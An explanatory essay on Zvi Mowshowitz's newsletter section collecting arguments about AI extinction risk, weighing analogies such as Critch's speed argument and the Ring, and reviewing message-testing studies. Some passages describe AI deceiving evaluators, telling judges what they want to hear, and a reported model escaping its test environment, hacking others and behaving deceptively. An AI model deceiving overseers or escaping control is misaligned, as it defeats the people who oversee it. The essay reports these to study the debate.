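# Zvi Mowshowitz's "Rhetorical Innovation" and the practice of refining arguments for AI risk

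## What "Rhetorical Innovation" is and what it contains

Rhetorical Innovation is a recurring section of the weekly newsletter on artificial intelligence (AI) that Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer in New York, publishes on his blog. He collects ways to argue that AI could kill everyone, such as analogies, slogans, replies to doubters, and articles worth sending to a relative, along with complaints about how people on both sides argue. Much of the material comes from other people's posts on Twitter (now X), and Mowshowitz usually adds his own opinion. The section has run since at least late May or early June 2023 and continued into 2026.

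### The newsletter and its readers

Before he wrote about AI, Mowshowitz was involved in a company called MetaMed and created a digital collectable card game, as he mentions in *AI #12*. His blog, Don't Worry About the Vase, still covers housing, education, fertility and games, but he describes it as primarily a blog about AI and considers himself a journalist. He usually publishes five posts a week, including the AI update. Everything is free to read, and a paid subscription unlocks nothing extra. The update also appears on LessWrong, a discussion site where many people who work on AI risk write. *Pick Your Poison*, from the AI podcast Cognitive Revolution, introduces him on his eleventh appearance as "the closest thing the field has to a running chronicle".

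Mowshowitz gives no audience figures on the blog's description page. The LessWrong comments under *AI #14* give some idea of the more active readers, who argue about whether language models have goals of their own and whether an AI that follows moral rules would be safer than one that pursues outcomes. He assumes his readers have this sort of background. In *AI #156 Part 2*, he recommends an introductory essay on the biggest risks and adds, "If you're reading this, you already know most of it." So the arguments he collects are less likely to convert his readers than to reach other people through those readers.

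The danger at issue is existential risk from AI, which is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. On 30 May 2023, hundreds of AI scientists and public figures signed a one-sentence statement asking the world to give the risk of extinction from AI the same kind of priority as pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety wrote the statement and included the text in its *AI Safety Newsletter #9*.

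Mowshowitz fears superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly all mental tasks. He likes much of today's AI, and in *AI #156 Part 2* he says that AI up to some reasonable level of capability is probably very good on balance, but that superintelligence is highly dangerous. The technical problem behind his fear is alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. He credits Anthropic, which makes Claude, with real progress in aligning current systems, but agrees with critics that this progress does not address the hard problems to come.

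### How an instalment works

Each issue opens with a table of contents that gives most sections a one-line summary, often a joke. The line for Rhetorical Innovation was "Have you tried letting the other side talk?" in *AI #14* and "Several good ideas" in *AI #15*. The tone had soured a little by January 2026, when the line in *AI #151* was "Muddling through and focusing on the wrong questions". A few months later, the line in *AI #170* was "It is time to go there". Mowshowitz bolds the sections he most recommends and, in recent issues, italicizes those a reader can safely skip.

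An instalment is a series of quotations and links, most of them followed by his verdict, which can run from three words to several paragraphs. He sometimes criticises arguments from his own side. In *AI #21* he quotes David Krueger, an AI researcher who argued that the harms AI already does to people with little power will grow into a threat to everyone. Mowshowitz restates the idea at some length and says he does not think Krueger "successfully makes the connection to extinction risk". The same instalment includes a proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of halting AI development, for protests outside data centres and investors' offices. Mowshowitz responds, "Seems reasonable to me."

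According to his notes on Don't Worry About the Vase, Mowshowitz edits the passages he quotes. He fixes typos, condenses, adds or removes paragraph breaks and sometimes paraphrases in square brackets, typically without marking the changes. He advises checking the original where exact wording matters. It matters fairly often in a section about phrasing, since his edits may have made a quoted line crisper.

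An issue starts with what Mowshowitz calls "mundane utility", the ordinary usefulness of AI products, then moves through jobs, business and regulation to the question of extinction towards the end. He writes that he hopes readers who come for the first part will stay for the last. Rhetorical Innovation, which is about how to argue about AI risk, usually comes near the start of that last part. After it, sometimes with other sections between, come "People Are Worried About AI Killing Everyone" and a companion section on people who are not, which report who believes what.

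Some of Mowshowitz's attempts at better rhetoric appear outside the Rhetorical Innovation section. In *AI #15*, the section on worried people includes a *Time* article by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, arguing that evolutionary pressure will favour selfish AI systems. Mowshowitz then offers a simpler version of the argument, which is that when something fitter enters the system, the less fit party should beware if it wants to stick around. A count of Rhetorical Innovation items therefore misses some of the rhetorical work in the newsletter.

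### When it began

Mowshowitz was using the heading by *AI #14*, published in the week of the extinction statement. In that instalment he discusses a complaint from an AI safety advocate who posts as Simeon. Simeon wrote that people who believe in a risk of extinction had been mocked for so many years that they now asked only for "risk assessments", even though their own premise called for a shutdown until someone could show the technology was safe. Mowshowitz said he would also settle for a society that weighed costs against benefits and acted on the answer.

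Mowshowitz had discussed similar questions two weeks before *AI #14*, in *AI #12*, under the heading "Richard Ngo on Communication Norms". Ngo, an AI researcher, had argued that in policy discussions listeners respond to what a claim implies as well as to what it literally states, so someone who says that X is worse than Y will seem to endorse causing Y to avoid X. In the same issue Mowshowitz praised two and a half minutes of television in which the investment strategist Peter Berezin explained the danger in plain language, and said this was how to talk to most people. That item also went under the heading for worried people. The new section, which began in *AI #14* or earlier, gave such material a regular place.

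### June 2023: choosing words

Much of the instalment in *AI #15* is about vocabulary, and almost none of it argues that AI is dangerous. Mowshowitz decides that "extinction risk" would serve better than "existential risk" for most people, because it is easier to understand and gives a more accurate impression, even if it is slightly less precise. (It leaves out futures in which humans survive but no longer control anything.) He thinks the word "extinction" clearly strengthened the previous week's statement. A reader commenting on *AI #14* gave another reason to drop "existential": the word is easy to hijack, because anyone can speak of an existential threat to employment or to a particular company, and after enough of that it means only "very serious".

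Other items concern the word "intelligence", which confuses people, and the labels "short-term" and "long-term" risk. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, wanted to retire the labels because extinction might also come soon. Mowshowitz called the lesser risks "mundane" and admitted that he had "no actual feedback on whether it is working". The same could be said of most of his verdicts. His case for the word "extinction" rested on his intuition and a discussion that agreed with it, which is reasonable evidence that the word is clear to people he talks to but weak evidence about anyone else.

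The rest of the instalment is about manners and motives. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, pointed out that most people who fear extinction would love to be wrong. Amanda Askell, a philosopher at Anthropic, wrote that most people who worry about extinction are sincere, as are most who worry about biased AI, and that nobody who rules this out can have a useful discussion. Mowshowitz mostly agreed but reserved the right to say that a particular person is arguing in bad faith. His standard for doing so was very high, and he thought one person had met it so far in the newsletter.

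### July 2023: Nolan and the documentary

By *AI #21* the section was livelier. The film *Oppenheimer* was about to open, and its director, Christopher Nolan, said on the American television programme *Morning Joe* that leading AI researchers refer to the present as their "Oppenheimer moment". Nolan called the story a cautionary tale and was encouraged that researchers were looking to it for a sense of accountability. Mowshowitz wrote "Bingo, sir" in the table of contents. He expected the film to be a big deal for the public argument, though he had not yet seen it and did not judge how well the making of the atomic bomb matches the making of AI.

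One exchange also considered reaching people through television. Someone suggested that anyone with a lot of money for AI safety should get Robert Miles, who makes explanatory videos on the subject, a documentary on HBO Max. Daniel Fitzgerald joked that HBO had already made one with Anthony Hopkins and cancelled it after four seasons, referring to *Westworld*, a drama about androids that turn on their owners. Another participant took the joke seriously and asked whom a new programme would reach that *Westworld*, or the existing books and news articles, had not.

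Ravi Parikh replied that some of his friends had watched *Westworld* without connecting it to AI risk, or had taken it as pure fiction, and that some of those same friends had liked the short animated films on the subject that he sent them. He was not sure a documentary was a good idea, but he did not think *Westworld* proved it was a bad one. Mowshowitz agreed with him about *Westworld*, which he thought was never meant to make the case for AI risk, and concluded that more media projects were certainly a good idea. "Certainly" is a strong word for a conclusion based on the reactions of one man's friends. Their reactions show that a viewer can miss the point of a drama, but not that a documentary would find a new audience or change its mind.

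The instalment also contains a good deal of actual argument, including Critch's comparison of how a much faster AI would see humans with how humans see plants, and several exchanges with people who want AI to advance as quickly as possible.

### February 2026: a letter to the family

*AI #156 Part 2* is half of an issue that had grown too long for one post. Its "Rhetorical Innovation" section opens with a letter that Rob Bensinger wrote to his friends and family to explain the current state of AI. Bensinger is at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that has warned about superintelligence for two decades. In the letter, he shared an essay that Matt Shumer had published the week before. Mowshowitz links to the letter without quoting it and says it "seems like a reasonable thing to send to such folks". He doesn't explain why or report how the recipients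 responded.

Unlike a clever reply on Twitter, a letter of this kind goes to people who know the writer and have some reason to trust him, and it gives him room to explain. Mowshowitz treats the letter as something his readers might find useful. He treats two other pieces in the instalment in much the same way, the introductory essay by the scientist Michael Nielsen and a *Time* article on poor preparation for biological and other weapons that AI might help people make.

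In the main comment on the debate, the columnist Matthew Yglesias observed that most arguments about AI concern what it can do now, and that many optimists expect good outcomes because they expect little further progress. Mowshowitz agreed with both points and found the first "super frustrating". The longest item is a dispute over AI companies' plan to have AI solve alignment, in which Mowshowitz thinks his ally Bensinger overstates how strict the conditions for success are.

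### What the mix looks like

These three instalments contain 25 items in total, counting each post, article or exchange as one. Advice on wording is classed as comment on the debate.

| Issue | New arguments and framings | Replies to opponents | Material to pass on | Comment on the debate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI #15*, June 2023 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| *AI #21*, July 2023 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
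| *AI #156 Part 2*, February 2026 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| All three | 4 | 5 | 4 | 12 | 25 |

Some of the sorting is a matter of taste. Nolan's remark counts as material to pass on because a reader could send the clip to someone, but it is also a framing. The one "new" item of 2026 is a comparison between AI and the ring in Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*, though Mowshowitz says versions of it go around from time to time.

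New arguments don't make up most of the section under any reasonable sorting of the items, at least in these issues. Nearly half the items are about the conduct of the debate, and all but four of those come from a single week in June 2023. Three instalments out of more than 150 issues are too few to show that Mowshowitz moved from settling the vocabulary to fighting opponents to looking for things to send to outsiders, though the table could be read that way. The mix changed at least as much in the six weeks between the first two instalments as in the two and a half years that followed, which suggests that the contents depend heavily on what people posted that week.

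## Analogies, framings and one-liners, tested one by one

Despite the name, a minority of what Mowshowitz collects under the heading "Rhetorical Innovation" is new arguments. These take three overlapping forms: analogies, framings and one-liners. An analogy argues that AI will resemble a familiar case in some stated respect. *Analogy bank for AI safety* gives the pattern: B has some property, A is like B in the ways that matter, so A has the property too. In its example, governments regulate cigarettes, and AI is like cigarettes in that it might do more harm than good, so governments should regulate AI.

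A framing presents the same facts in different words or with a different emphasis. A one-liner is an argument or reply short enough to repeat from memory. In *AI #21*, Andrew Critch repeats a popular one-liner that is also an analogy: he can't predict how a world-class chess program will checkmate you, but he can predict who will win.

### Humans as plants

Critch's longer argument in the same instalment starts from the difference in speed between neurons, which fire at most about 1,000 times a second, and computer chips, which switch about a million times faster. He expects that over the next decade AI will run between 100 and a million times as fast as a human, and argues that people would look to such a system more like plants than animals, "big slow chunks of biofuel" with faint signs of intelligence. He concludes that humanity is very unlikely to survive without internationally enforced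 speed limits on AI.

A mind thinking at 100 times human speed would do about 33 days of human thinking in an eight-hour day. At a million times human speed, it would do about 11.6 days' worth in one second.

| Speed relative to a human | Thought in one second | Thought in an eight-hour day |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 1 minute 40 seconds | 33 days |
| 1 million times | 11.6 days | 913 years |
| 10 million times | 116 days | 9,130 years |

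The last row comes from an earlier version of the argument, Critch's *Slow motion videos as AI risk intuition pumps*. A reader there guessed that the figure of 10 million came from dividing a chip's billion cycles a second by a neuron's 100 firings. A neuron that fires 1,000 times a second would give a figure of 1 million. A chip's clock rate also doesn't measure how fast an AI system thinks, because one step of reasoning takes an enormous number of chip operations. Readers of the post found a speedup of 10 million times implausible and 100 times quite plausible, and one thought the argument mostly held at the lower figure.

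People kept asking Critch for a single story of how AI goes wrong, and when he gave one, they thought of a way to prevent it and stopped worrying. So he began arguing from speed, showing them a slow-motion film in which people barely move. One reader calculated from the frame rate that the film slows people about 26 times rather than 100. If anything, this helps Critch's argument, since people already look like statues at about a quarter of the lowest speed advantage he expects AI to have.

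Mowshowitz writes that the speed gap alone suggests things "will not end well" if humans lack other advantages of similar size. The best candidate for such an advantage is the slowness of the physical world, since an AI has to act through machines, factories and people that run at their usual pace. A reader of Critch's post pointed out that moving a drone 100 times faster would take at least 10,000 times the energy, because kinetic energy rises with the square of speed. Others replied that an AI which finds ways round slow humans will beat one that waits for them, and that a fast AI could hold thousands of phone calls at once with full attention on each. Physical slowness is a good objection to the million-fold figures, at least for tasks that involve moving objects, but it does much less to reduce an advantage in planning, persuading or writing software.

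We also can't infer what the AI wants from its speed. People clear some plants, but they tend wheat and other crops because they eat them. The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach, who made a similar comparison with trees, hoped that humans could keep "a useful or at least decorative role". Connor Leahy, an AI safety campaigner, called this fatalistic and said people should prevent such an outcome instead of hoping. Mowshowitz agreed with Leahy. He doubted that humans would make efficient decorations and had no idea how they could stay useful in the long run. He may be right, but the argument now depends on humans being useless to the AI and on the AI not caring about them, and the numbers in the table aren't evidence for either.

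Critch expects someone to answer that plants are still around. He grants that AI might keep humans in nature reserves but thinks it unlikely. He adds that about 99.9% of all species have gone extinct, so extinction is the "ordinary" thing to happen to a species. But that figure covers billions of years. Biologists commonly put the lifespan of a typical species at between one and ten million years, which makes its chance of dying out in any one decade between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million. Almost all of those species also vanished before humans existed. The figure is a fair answer to someone who thinks extinction never happens, but it is almost no evidence about the coming decade.

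### The wish machine in the desert

By February 2026 Mowshowitz was spending more time on what AI companies planned to do about the danger. In *AI #156 Part 2* he quotes the podcast host Rob Wiblin's observation that every leading company's stated plan is to "use AI to make AI safe". Mowshowitz calls this the only plan anyone has and the worst possible one.

Yudkowsky objects that nobody can check an AI's proposals for aligning superintelligence. Developers train an AI by adjusting it until it scores well, and he argues that no score can capture whether such a proposal would succeed. In his view, training on human scores rewards whatever fools the scorers best, and a debate between two AIs before human judges is won by the one that tells the judges what they want to hear.

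Rob Bensinger describes the plan to have AI solve alignment as two gambles taken at once. The first is that AI will be able to solve alignment well before it is capable enough to start seeking power. The second is that an AI told to do alignment work will actually do the work its makers intend, even though experts disagree about what such work looks like and are easy to trick into seeing progress.

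His desert machine illustrates the second gamble. Suppose a traveller finds a machine that seems to grant wishes, understands English perfectly and has no interest in power. It could still be one of thousands of possible machines that do something else that tends to coincide with granting wishes. Even if this machine really does grant wishes, a later and more capable model might not.

So good behaviour so far doesn't settle what the machine is doing. But this doesn't mean the machine is probably doing something bad, because counting the possible machines doesn't tell us how likely each one is. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, who founded the AI company Mechanize, make this objection in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) to a similar passage in Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that when a colleague brings home-made cookies to the office, many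 motives would fit, including a plot to poison everyone, but it would be silly to suspect poison without specific evidence. They add that OpenAI made its models far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 by releasing them, watching for problems and fixing what it found.

People trust a colleague's cookies because they have long experience of colleagues, but nobody has experience of superintelligence. The record of the GPT models is evidence, but it comes from systems that people could still correct, and Bensinger is asking about the versions that come after those.

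Mowshowitz takes a position between them. He thinks Bensinger's conditions are too strict, and that this matters a lot in practice, because the companies don't need to solve all of alignment at the first attempt. They are counting on a series of fixes, each good enough for the time being, to hold off power-seeking until AI can help solve the full problem. He calls this "not a completely hopeless plan", with some slack, though less than most people think. He still thinks Bensinger's intuition is the right one to start from. He had already agreed with Yudkowsky that nobody will know whether the plan works, and that the decision-makers are rather easy to fool, largely because they want to be fooled.

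### Boromir and the Ring

Two posts in the same instalment compare AI with the ring in *The Lord of the Rings*. Boromir is a brave soldier who wants to use the enemy's ring against the enemy and tries to take it from the hobbit who carries it. The account Librarianshipwreck wrote that everyone thinks they're Boromir, confident that they can use the ring for good, when it has to go into the fires of Mount Doom. Another poster, Yanco, corrected this to say that everyone thinks they are *not* Boromir. Yanco's version is better because readers know that Boromir fails, and nobody sees themselves as him. Mowshowitz commented only on the comparison's faithfulness to Tolkien, saying that it was in the original spirit and that "Tolkien would approve".

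The comparison holds up well as a point about people. If everyone who wants a dangerous power is sure they would use it wisely, and many of them are wrong, then their confidence is poor evidence that they would. This applies to rivals as much as to the person under attack. In *OpenAI 13 Altman at TED and OpenAI cutting corners on safety*, Mowshowitz describes an interview in which Chris Anderson, the head of TED, showed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, a picture of the ring. Anderson raised Elon Musk's claim that the ring had corrupted Altman, and noted that the same could plausibly be said of Musk. Mowshowitz thought Anderson was correct.

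The comparison assumes much more about AI. There is only one ring, and throwing it into a volcano destroys it, but many companies build AI, and destroying one company's models would leave the others and the know-how in place. The ring is also unsafe to use at all, whereas Mowshowitz welcomes AI below a certain level.

Most importantly, the ring corrupts whoever holds it, while Mowshowitz mainly fears a superintelligence that nobody controls, however virtuous its makers. A defender of the analogy could reply that Tolkien's ring has something like a will of its own and serves the enemy who made it, so Boromir misjudged the ring as well as himself. This makes the parallel closer, but whether a superintelligence would have aims of its own is one of the main points in dispute, and the analogy gives no reason to believe that it would.

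### The sales call

Some people dismiss warnings of extinction as AI companies advertising how powerful their products are. Riley Goodside, a specialist in writing prompts for language models, answered with a joke that appears in *AI #21*. In it, a customer on a video call says another company's model is cheaper. The vendor replies, "Ours may one day murder us all", and the customer buys at once. Mowshowitz comments only, "It could happen."

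Without the joke, the argument is that marketing is meant to win customers and threatening to kill them won't do that, so warnings of extinction aren't marketing. This works if customers are the audience. But companies also talk to investors, who may be attracted to a technology that powerful, and to governments, which may write rules that suit whoever seems to understand the danger.

The media critic Jeff Jarvis (2026), in *A glossary for AI cultists vs. us*, has this wider audience in mind. He objects to a *Politico* headline after the November midterm elections that used "AI doomers" for the safety hawks, populists and child-safety advocates who had united against AI companies. Jarvis says the real doomers are the people who say their own technology could doom humankind and then conclude that they should have "unfettered control over it". He thinks they use words such as "safety" and "doom"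 in a private sense to confuse the public debate. Goodside's joke doesn't answer this objection, since Jarvis isn't talking about sales.

Jarvis's charge is also flawed, because it fits only people who both issue the warnings and build the technology. Yet he applies it to Yudkowsky, whom he calls the "primary prophet" of doom, while reporting that Yudkowsky wants all AI stopped until people are ready, which would be an odd demand from someone who wanted to run the industry. Even where the charge fits, it concerns motive, and people who stand to gain from a warning can still be right about the danger.

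Goodside's joke may still be useful against the cruder version of the charge, that existential risk is "a marketing stunt". In *AI #156 Part 2*, Mowshowitz complains that opponents have convinced many lawmakers of this.

### Two framings

Matthew Yglesias observed that many people who are optimistic about AI outcomes are pessimistic about AI capabilities. This groups the people in the debate differently but adds no new information about AI. Mowshowitz agreed, and added that self-described optimists hate to hear their position called pessimistic in any sense because they want to keep the more appealing label.

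The observation is useful because it helps identify a crux, a belief that would change a person's conclusion if it changed. If somebody is calm because they expect AI to stall, the discussion should be about whether it will, not how a superintelligence would behave. Yglesias said "many", though, and plenty of optimists don't fit. Barnett and colleagues allow that AI may one day be able to resist human control, but expect people to find and fix problems along the way. Bach expects the world to become "radically more interesting and beautiful". It would be pointless to tell either that they are secretly pessimists about capabilities.

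Disagreements are easier to address when people volunteer their crux, as Garry Tan, the head of the startup investor Y Combinator, did in *AI #21*. Tan's crux was whether superintelligence will have "inherent intent". If it will, he said, the people worried about safety have a point. He thought it more likely that it won't, and in that case he favored releasing models openly so that more good people have better AI. Mowshowitz was delighted to have a definite claim to respond to. He replied that if anyone can download a superintelligence, some people will give it goals, so it hardly matters whether it would have had any by itself.

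David Krueger's framing tries to connect the debate about present harms with the debate about extinction. He starts with automated systems that deny people government benefits or accuse them of fraud without a proper way to appeal. His other example is an employee who may overrule a computer's recommendation but risks paperwork and legal trouble each time, and never gets into trouble for following it. In both cases an organisation removes human judgement in the name of efficiency and pursues a crude measure of success, often money for those with power.

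Krueger then asks why this wouldn't just concentrate power in a few hands. He answers that the same pressure reaches more and more senior positions, because anyone who refuses to automate loses out to a competitor who doesn't, and the powerful have no effective way to agree to stop.

Mowshowitz found the connection to extinction missing and restated the idea as a world that people gradually put on autopilot until AIs direct most of what happens, towards wrong goals that are hard to change. He added that things could then go badly by themselves or an AI could exploit the situation. He is right that Krueger doesn't explain why everyone dies, but existential risk also includes a permanent loss of human control, which Krueger's account does reach if nobody interrupts the process.

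### What an analogy can prove

*AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* reports that people use and dispute metaphors about AI so quickly that there is often confusion over how to evaluate them. A metaphor's weak point is usually the claim that the two things are alike in the ways that matter.

Some arguments by analogy don't even get that far. A common reply to fears about AI is that people once feared coffee, and coffee turned out to be fine. But people also worried too little about tobacco and leaded petrol. One false alarm shows that alarms can be false, which everybody knew. (Coffee is a poor choice anyway. Kings worried that people would plot revolution in coffee houses, and some people did.)

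People worried about AI also use historical examples. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms, and within about a day Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction. This is a good story for someone who is certain that superintelligence is impossible, but it can't show that superintelligence is likely, just as the coffee example can't show that AI is safe. To estimate a probability from such cases, someone would have to collect all the alarms and confident dismissals, including the inconvenient ones, and then argue that AI belongs in the same category.

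A speaker can also choose a comparison for the mood it creates. Someone who wants to warn about AI may compare it to a baby chimpanzee, which is charming until it grows up and attacks its owner, while someone who wants to reassure can pick a golden retriever. Neither animal is evidence about AI. *Analogy bank for AI safety* refers readers to a post by Matthew Barnett on how analogies mislead an audience that treats them as support for a conclusion. The chimpanzee is still useful as a counterexample to the claim that a kind upbringing always produces a safe adult.

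Giving up explicit analogies wouldn't solve the problem, because arguments can still rely on unstated ones, which are harder to challenge. A forecast that AI systems will grow up among people and become their friends sounds like plain description, but much of its comfort comes from an unspoken comparison with children.

Readers had this sort of argument about *That Alien Message the animation*, which Arthur Frost adapted from a story by Yudkowsky. The story presents Critch's speed argument from the point of view of the faster minds. Humans live in a simulation run by slow, rather dim aliens, and have a million years to plan their escape while three hours pass outside. They are roughly three billion times faster than the aliens, a ratio about 3,000 times Critch's highest figure in *AI #21*. One reader called it a fun story and "a really bad analogy for AI risk", because the humans in it have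 a universe's worth of computing power and can run their own physical experiments, while an AI gets whatever people allow it. The reader added that real AIs will follow many weaker ones, whose failures could warn people. Another reader answered that nobody should decide anything by finding the most similar story in "a little bag of stories". Stories can help to build a general model of how things work, but the model is what has to make good predictions in a new situation.

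Barnett and colleagues complain that Yudkowsky and Soares fill their book with parables where there should be evidence, and they count about 800 words of dialogue between two aliens in the chapter on why AI would turn out misaligned. They also use analogies themselves, such as the one about cookies. Their strongest point concerns the book's comparison between evolution and gradient descent, the procedure that trains AI models through many small adjustments to the numbers inside them. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody can predict what a trained AI will want, just as nobody could have predicted from natural selection that humans would love ice cream. Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution can adjust only the genome, which contains nothing that an animal learns in its lifetime, whereas gradient descent adjusts every part of the network directly. They think training is more like a person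 learning from a culture, and people taught that lending at interest is immoral do reliably come to believe it.

Commenters objected that Barnett and colleagues demand too much experimental evidence. If a danger appears only in very capable systems, its absence from weaker ones proves little, and a logical argument can still give reason to worry. The objection is fair, but it defends an argument only once someone has written down the premises. Critch's talk of plants, for example, would need a premise about what the AI wants.

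## What experiments show about which messages persuade

When Mowshowitz calls an argument good, he is giving one informed reader's judgement, and he usually agreed with the conclusion already. In a message test, by contrast, researchers show people different wordings of an argument and measure the effect on their beliefs or their support for a policy.

### How a message test works

Researchers randomly assign people to read different wordings. This makes the groups alike on average, so a later difference between them probably comes from the wording. A control group reads nothing or something unrelated. Researchers need this group to separate the effect of the message from the effect of answering the same question twice. They then measure an outcome, and in the best tests they measure it again weeks later to see whether the effect has lasted.

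Liking a message, believing it, still believing it a month later and acting on it are separate outcomes, and a message that achieves one may not achieve the others. *How climate movements can use social media*, from the London School of Economics, describes a trial of climate change messages by researchers at the school. People said that gentle, polite messages would motivate them, but when the researchers tried the messages on 350,000 Facebook users, urgent ones that told people what to do worked better.

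### Do warnings of extinction crowd out other worries?

Critics often say that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about existential risk. A second group read five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in style.

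The existential-risk headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. An average rise of 0.25 would result if one person in four moved up one point and the rest didn't change. Concern about immediate harms didn't consistently fall, and people still thought those harms more likely than catastrophe. Hoes and Gilardi don't describe a follow-up survey, so we don't know how long the effect lasted.

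In *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* (2025), Mowshowitz called the experiments' result "rather definitive". He thought that existential-risk headlines clearly raised concern about immediate harms, at least as much as headlines about those harms did. But once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they had run, the rise was significant in the first experiment and not in the third. In the second, there was a hint that people rated the impact of immediate harms lower, by 0.42 points out of ten. The experiments are evidence against the idea that worry about one kind of risk reduces worry about the other, but they are much weaker evidence for Mowshowitz's view that one increases the other.

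He also quotes Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who once made the distraction argument but has given it up. Narayanan distinguishes between distracting individuals and distracting the coalitions that influence policy, and believes neither has happened. The experiments concern only individuals, however, and the 2026 review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* treats the effect on funding and regulators' attention as an open question.

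### False winners

Suppose a campaigner tests 20 wordings, none of which works better than the control. At the usual 5% significance level, each wording has a 5% chance of appearing to win by luck. If the tests are independent, the chance that none appears to win is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so there is a 64% chance that at least one does. In practice the wordings usually share a control group, which makes their errors correlated. With groups of equal size, the chance of a false winner is then nearer one in three, which is still too high for the result to be a good basis for spending a campaign's budget.

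The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Each of the 20 wordings would then have to pass at the 0.25% level, which brings the chance of any false winner to just under 5%.

Hoes and Gilardi wrote down 69 hypotheses before collecting their data and adjusted their results for the number of tests. In the third experiment they also measured AI's capability to cause a catastrophe on a ten-point scale. The existential-risk headlines raised the rating with a p-value of 0.04, which means that a difference this large would turn up about 4% of the time if the headlines did nothing. After the adjustment the p-value was 0.25. Anyone who had run only that test would have announced a success. (The effect may well be real, since the five-point version of the same question passed easily. Adjustments can hide true effects as well as false ones.)

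Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, gave each of 100 Americans one of four short texts. Concern rose most among those who read a story about gradually losing control, by an average of 1.88 points, compared with 1.24 for a text on how AI takes its goals literally. But differences this large among the four texts would turn up about 18% of the time if all four were equally good. Wilson accepts that the result isn't significant and calls the story's lead preliminary.

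He is more confident that the texts work, because 79% of readers reported more concern afterwards. But he had no control group, and he asked people directly how the reading had changed their concern, which encourages them to say it increased. Twenty of the 100 readers were his friends and family.

### Extinction against jobs and power bills

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) compared messages on six themes. They showed each of 1,063 Americans 15 sets of four messages, drawn at random from a list of 18, and asked which message in each set would make them most likely to take action and which least likely. Messages about jobs scored best, followed by messages about children, and messages about existential risk scored worst. Existential risk did relatively well among people aged 18 to 24, but still came fourth.

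This method ranks the messages reliably but can't show whether any of them works, because one would come first and another last whether all 18 moved people or none did. The answers are also people's predictions about themselves, and such predictions were wrong in the climate trial. Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the result to people's reluctance to think about death and their poor grasp of exponential growth, but acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that either affects how people respond to messages about AI.

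A British trial came closer to measuring action. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a LessWrong post by a technology founder, reports that in March 2026 Social Change Lab randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms from AI. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of participants later signed a real petition for AI regulation, but that figure combines all the groups, so it doesn't show which harm produced the signatures.

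The founder finds the same pattern outside the trial. About 300 people came to the largest protest held by PauseAI, a group that campaigns on extinction risk, while a petition against one data centre in Pennsylvania collected more than 1,800 signatures. This comparison is much weaker evidence than the trial, because signing a petition takes far less time than attending a protest, and the people in Pennsylvania were objecting to something about to be built near their homes.

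The argument about extinction was more persuasive when it cited something that had already happened. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups held in July and August, where people reacted to a script as they heard it. The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives didn't. In August the researchers replaced the warnings with an account of an OpenAI model that had escaped its closed test environment, hacked others and behaved deceptively. They report a "sizable persuasive effect" and say that many participants, most of whom hadn't heard of the incident, were horrified.

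Engagious gives no sample size and had no control group. It also changed other parts of the script between rounds, such as adding an admission that the danger sounds like science fiction, so the incident may not explain the whole effect. People in the July groups supported the six proposed policies, which included government testing and compulsory reporting of incidents, whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. A campaigner who wants those policies may not need to persuade people that AI could cause extinction.

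### Changing minds, and for how long

In March 2026 Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The physicist Greg Kestin then spent about 35 minutes asking him questions and raising counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys taken before and after the event. Among the 89 people who answered both, the average estimate of the chance of human extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but people chose from ranges such as 40–60% and 60–80%, so the median could only move by a whole range. Most people (61%) gave the same answer both times.

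| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Estimate went up | Estimate went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert (by their own account) | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

One other person had heard nothing about the subject before. The fall among experts is based on only two people and could easily be chance. The pattern among the others is more believable, because newcomers have more to learn when they first hear about a subject.

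Kestin and Soares show that luck is very unlikely to explain the overall rise. The main alternative explanation is that the choice of audience and the setting influenced the answers. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title and had just spent an hour with a speaker who hoped to alarm them. Anonymous answers reduce the pressure to agree with him but don't remove it. There was no control group, and nobody asked the audience again a month later.

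Studies on other subjects suggest that this last omission matters. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), one conversation with an AI assistant that openly argued for a position moved people by 0.36 standard deviations, a large effect for a political message. Eight weeks of covert persuasion by AI moved the vote on a proposal by an estimated one percentage point, a result compatible with no effect. The two figures use different units, and the researchers think people may have had too few persuasive conversations. Still, the results give campaigners reason to doubt that the survey result will carry over into ordinary life.

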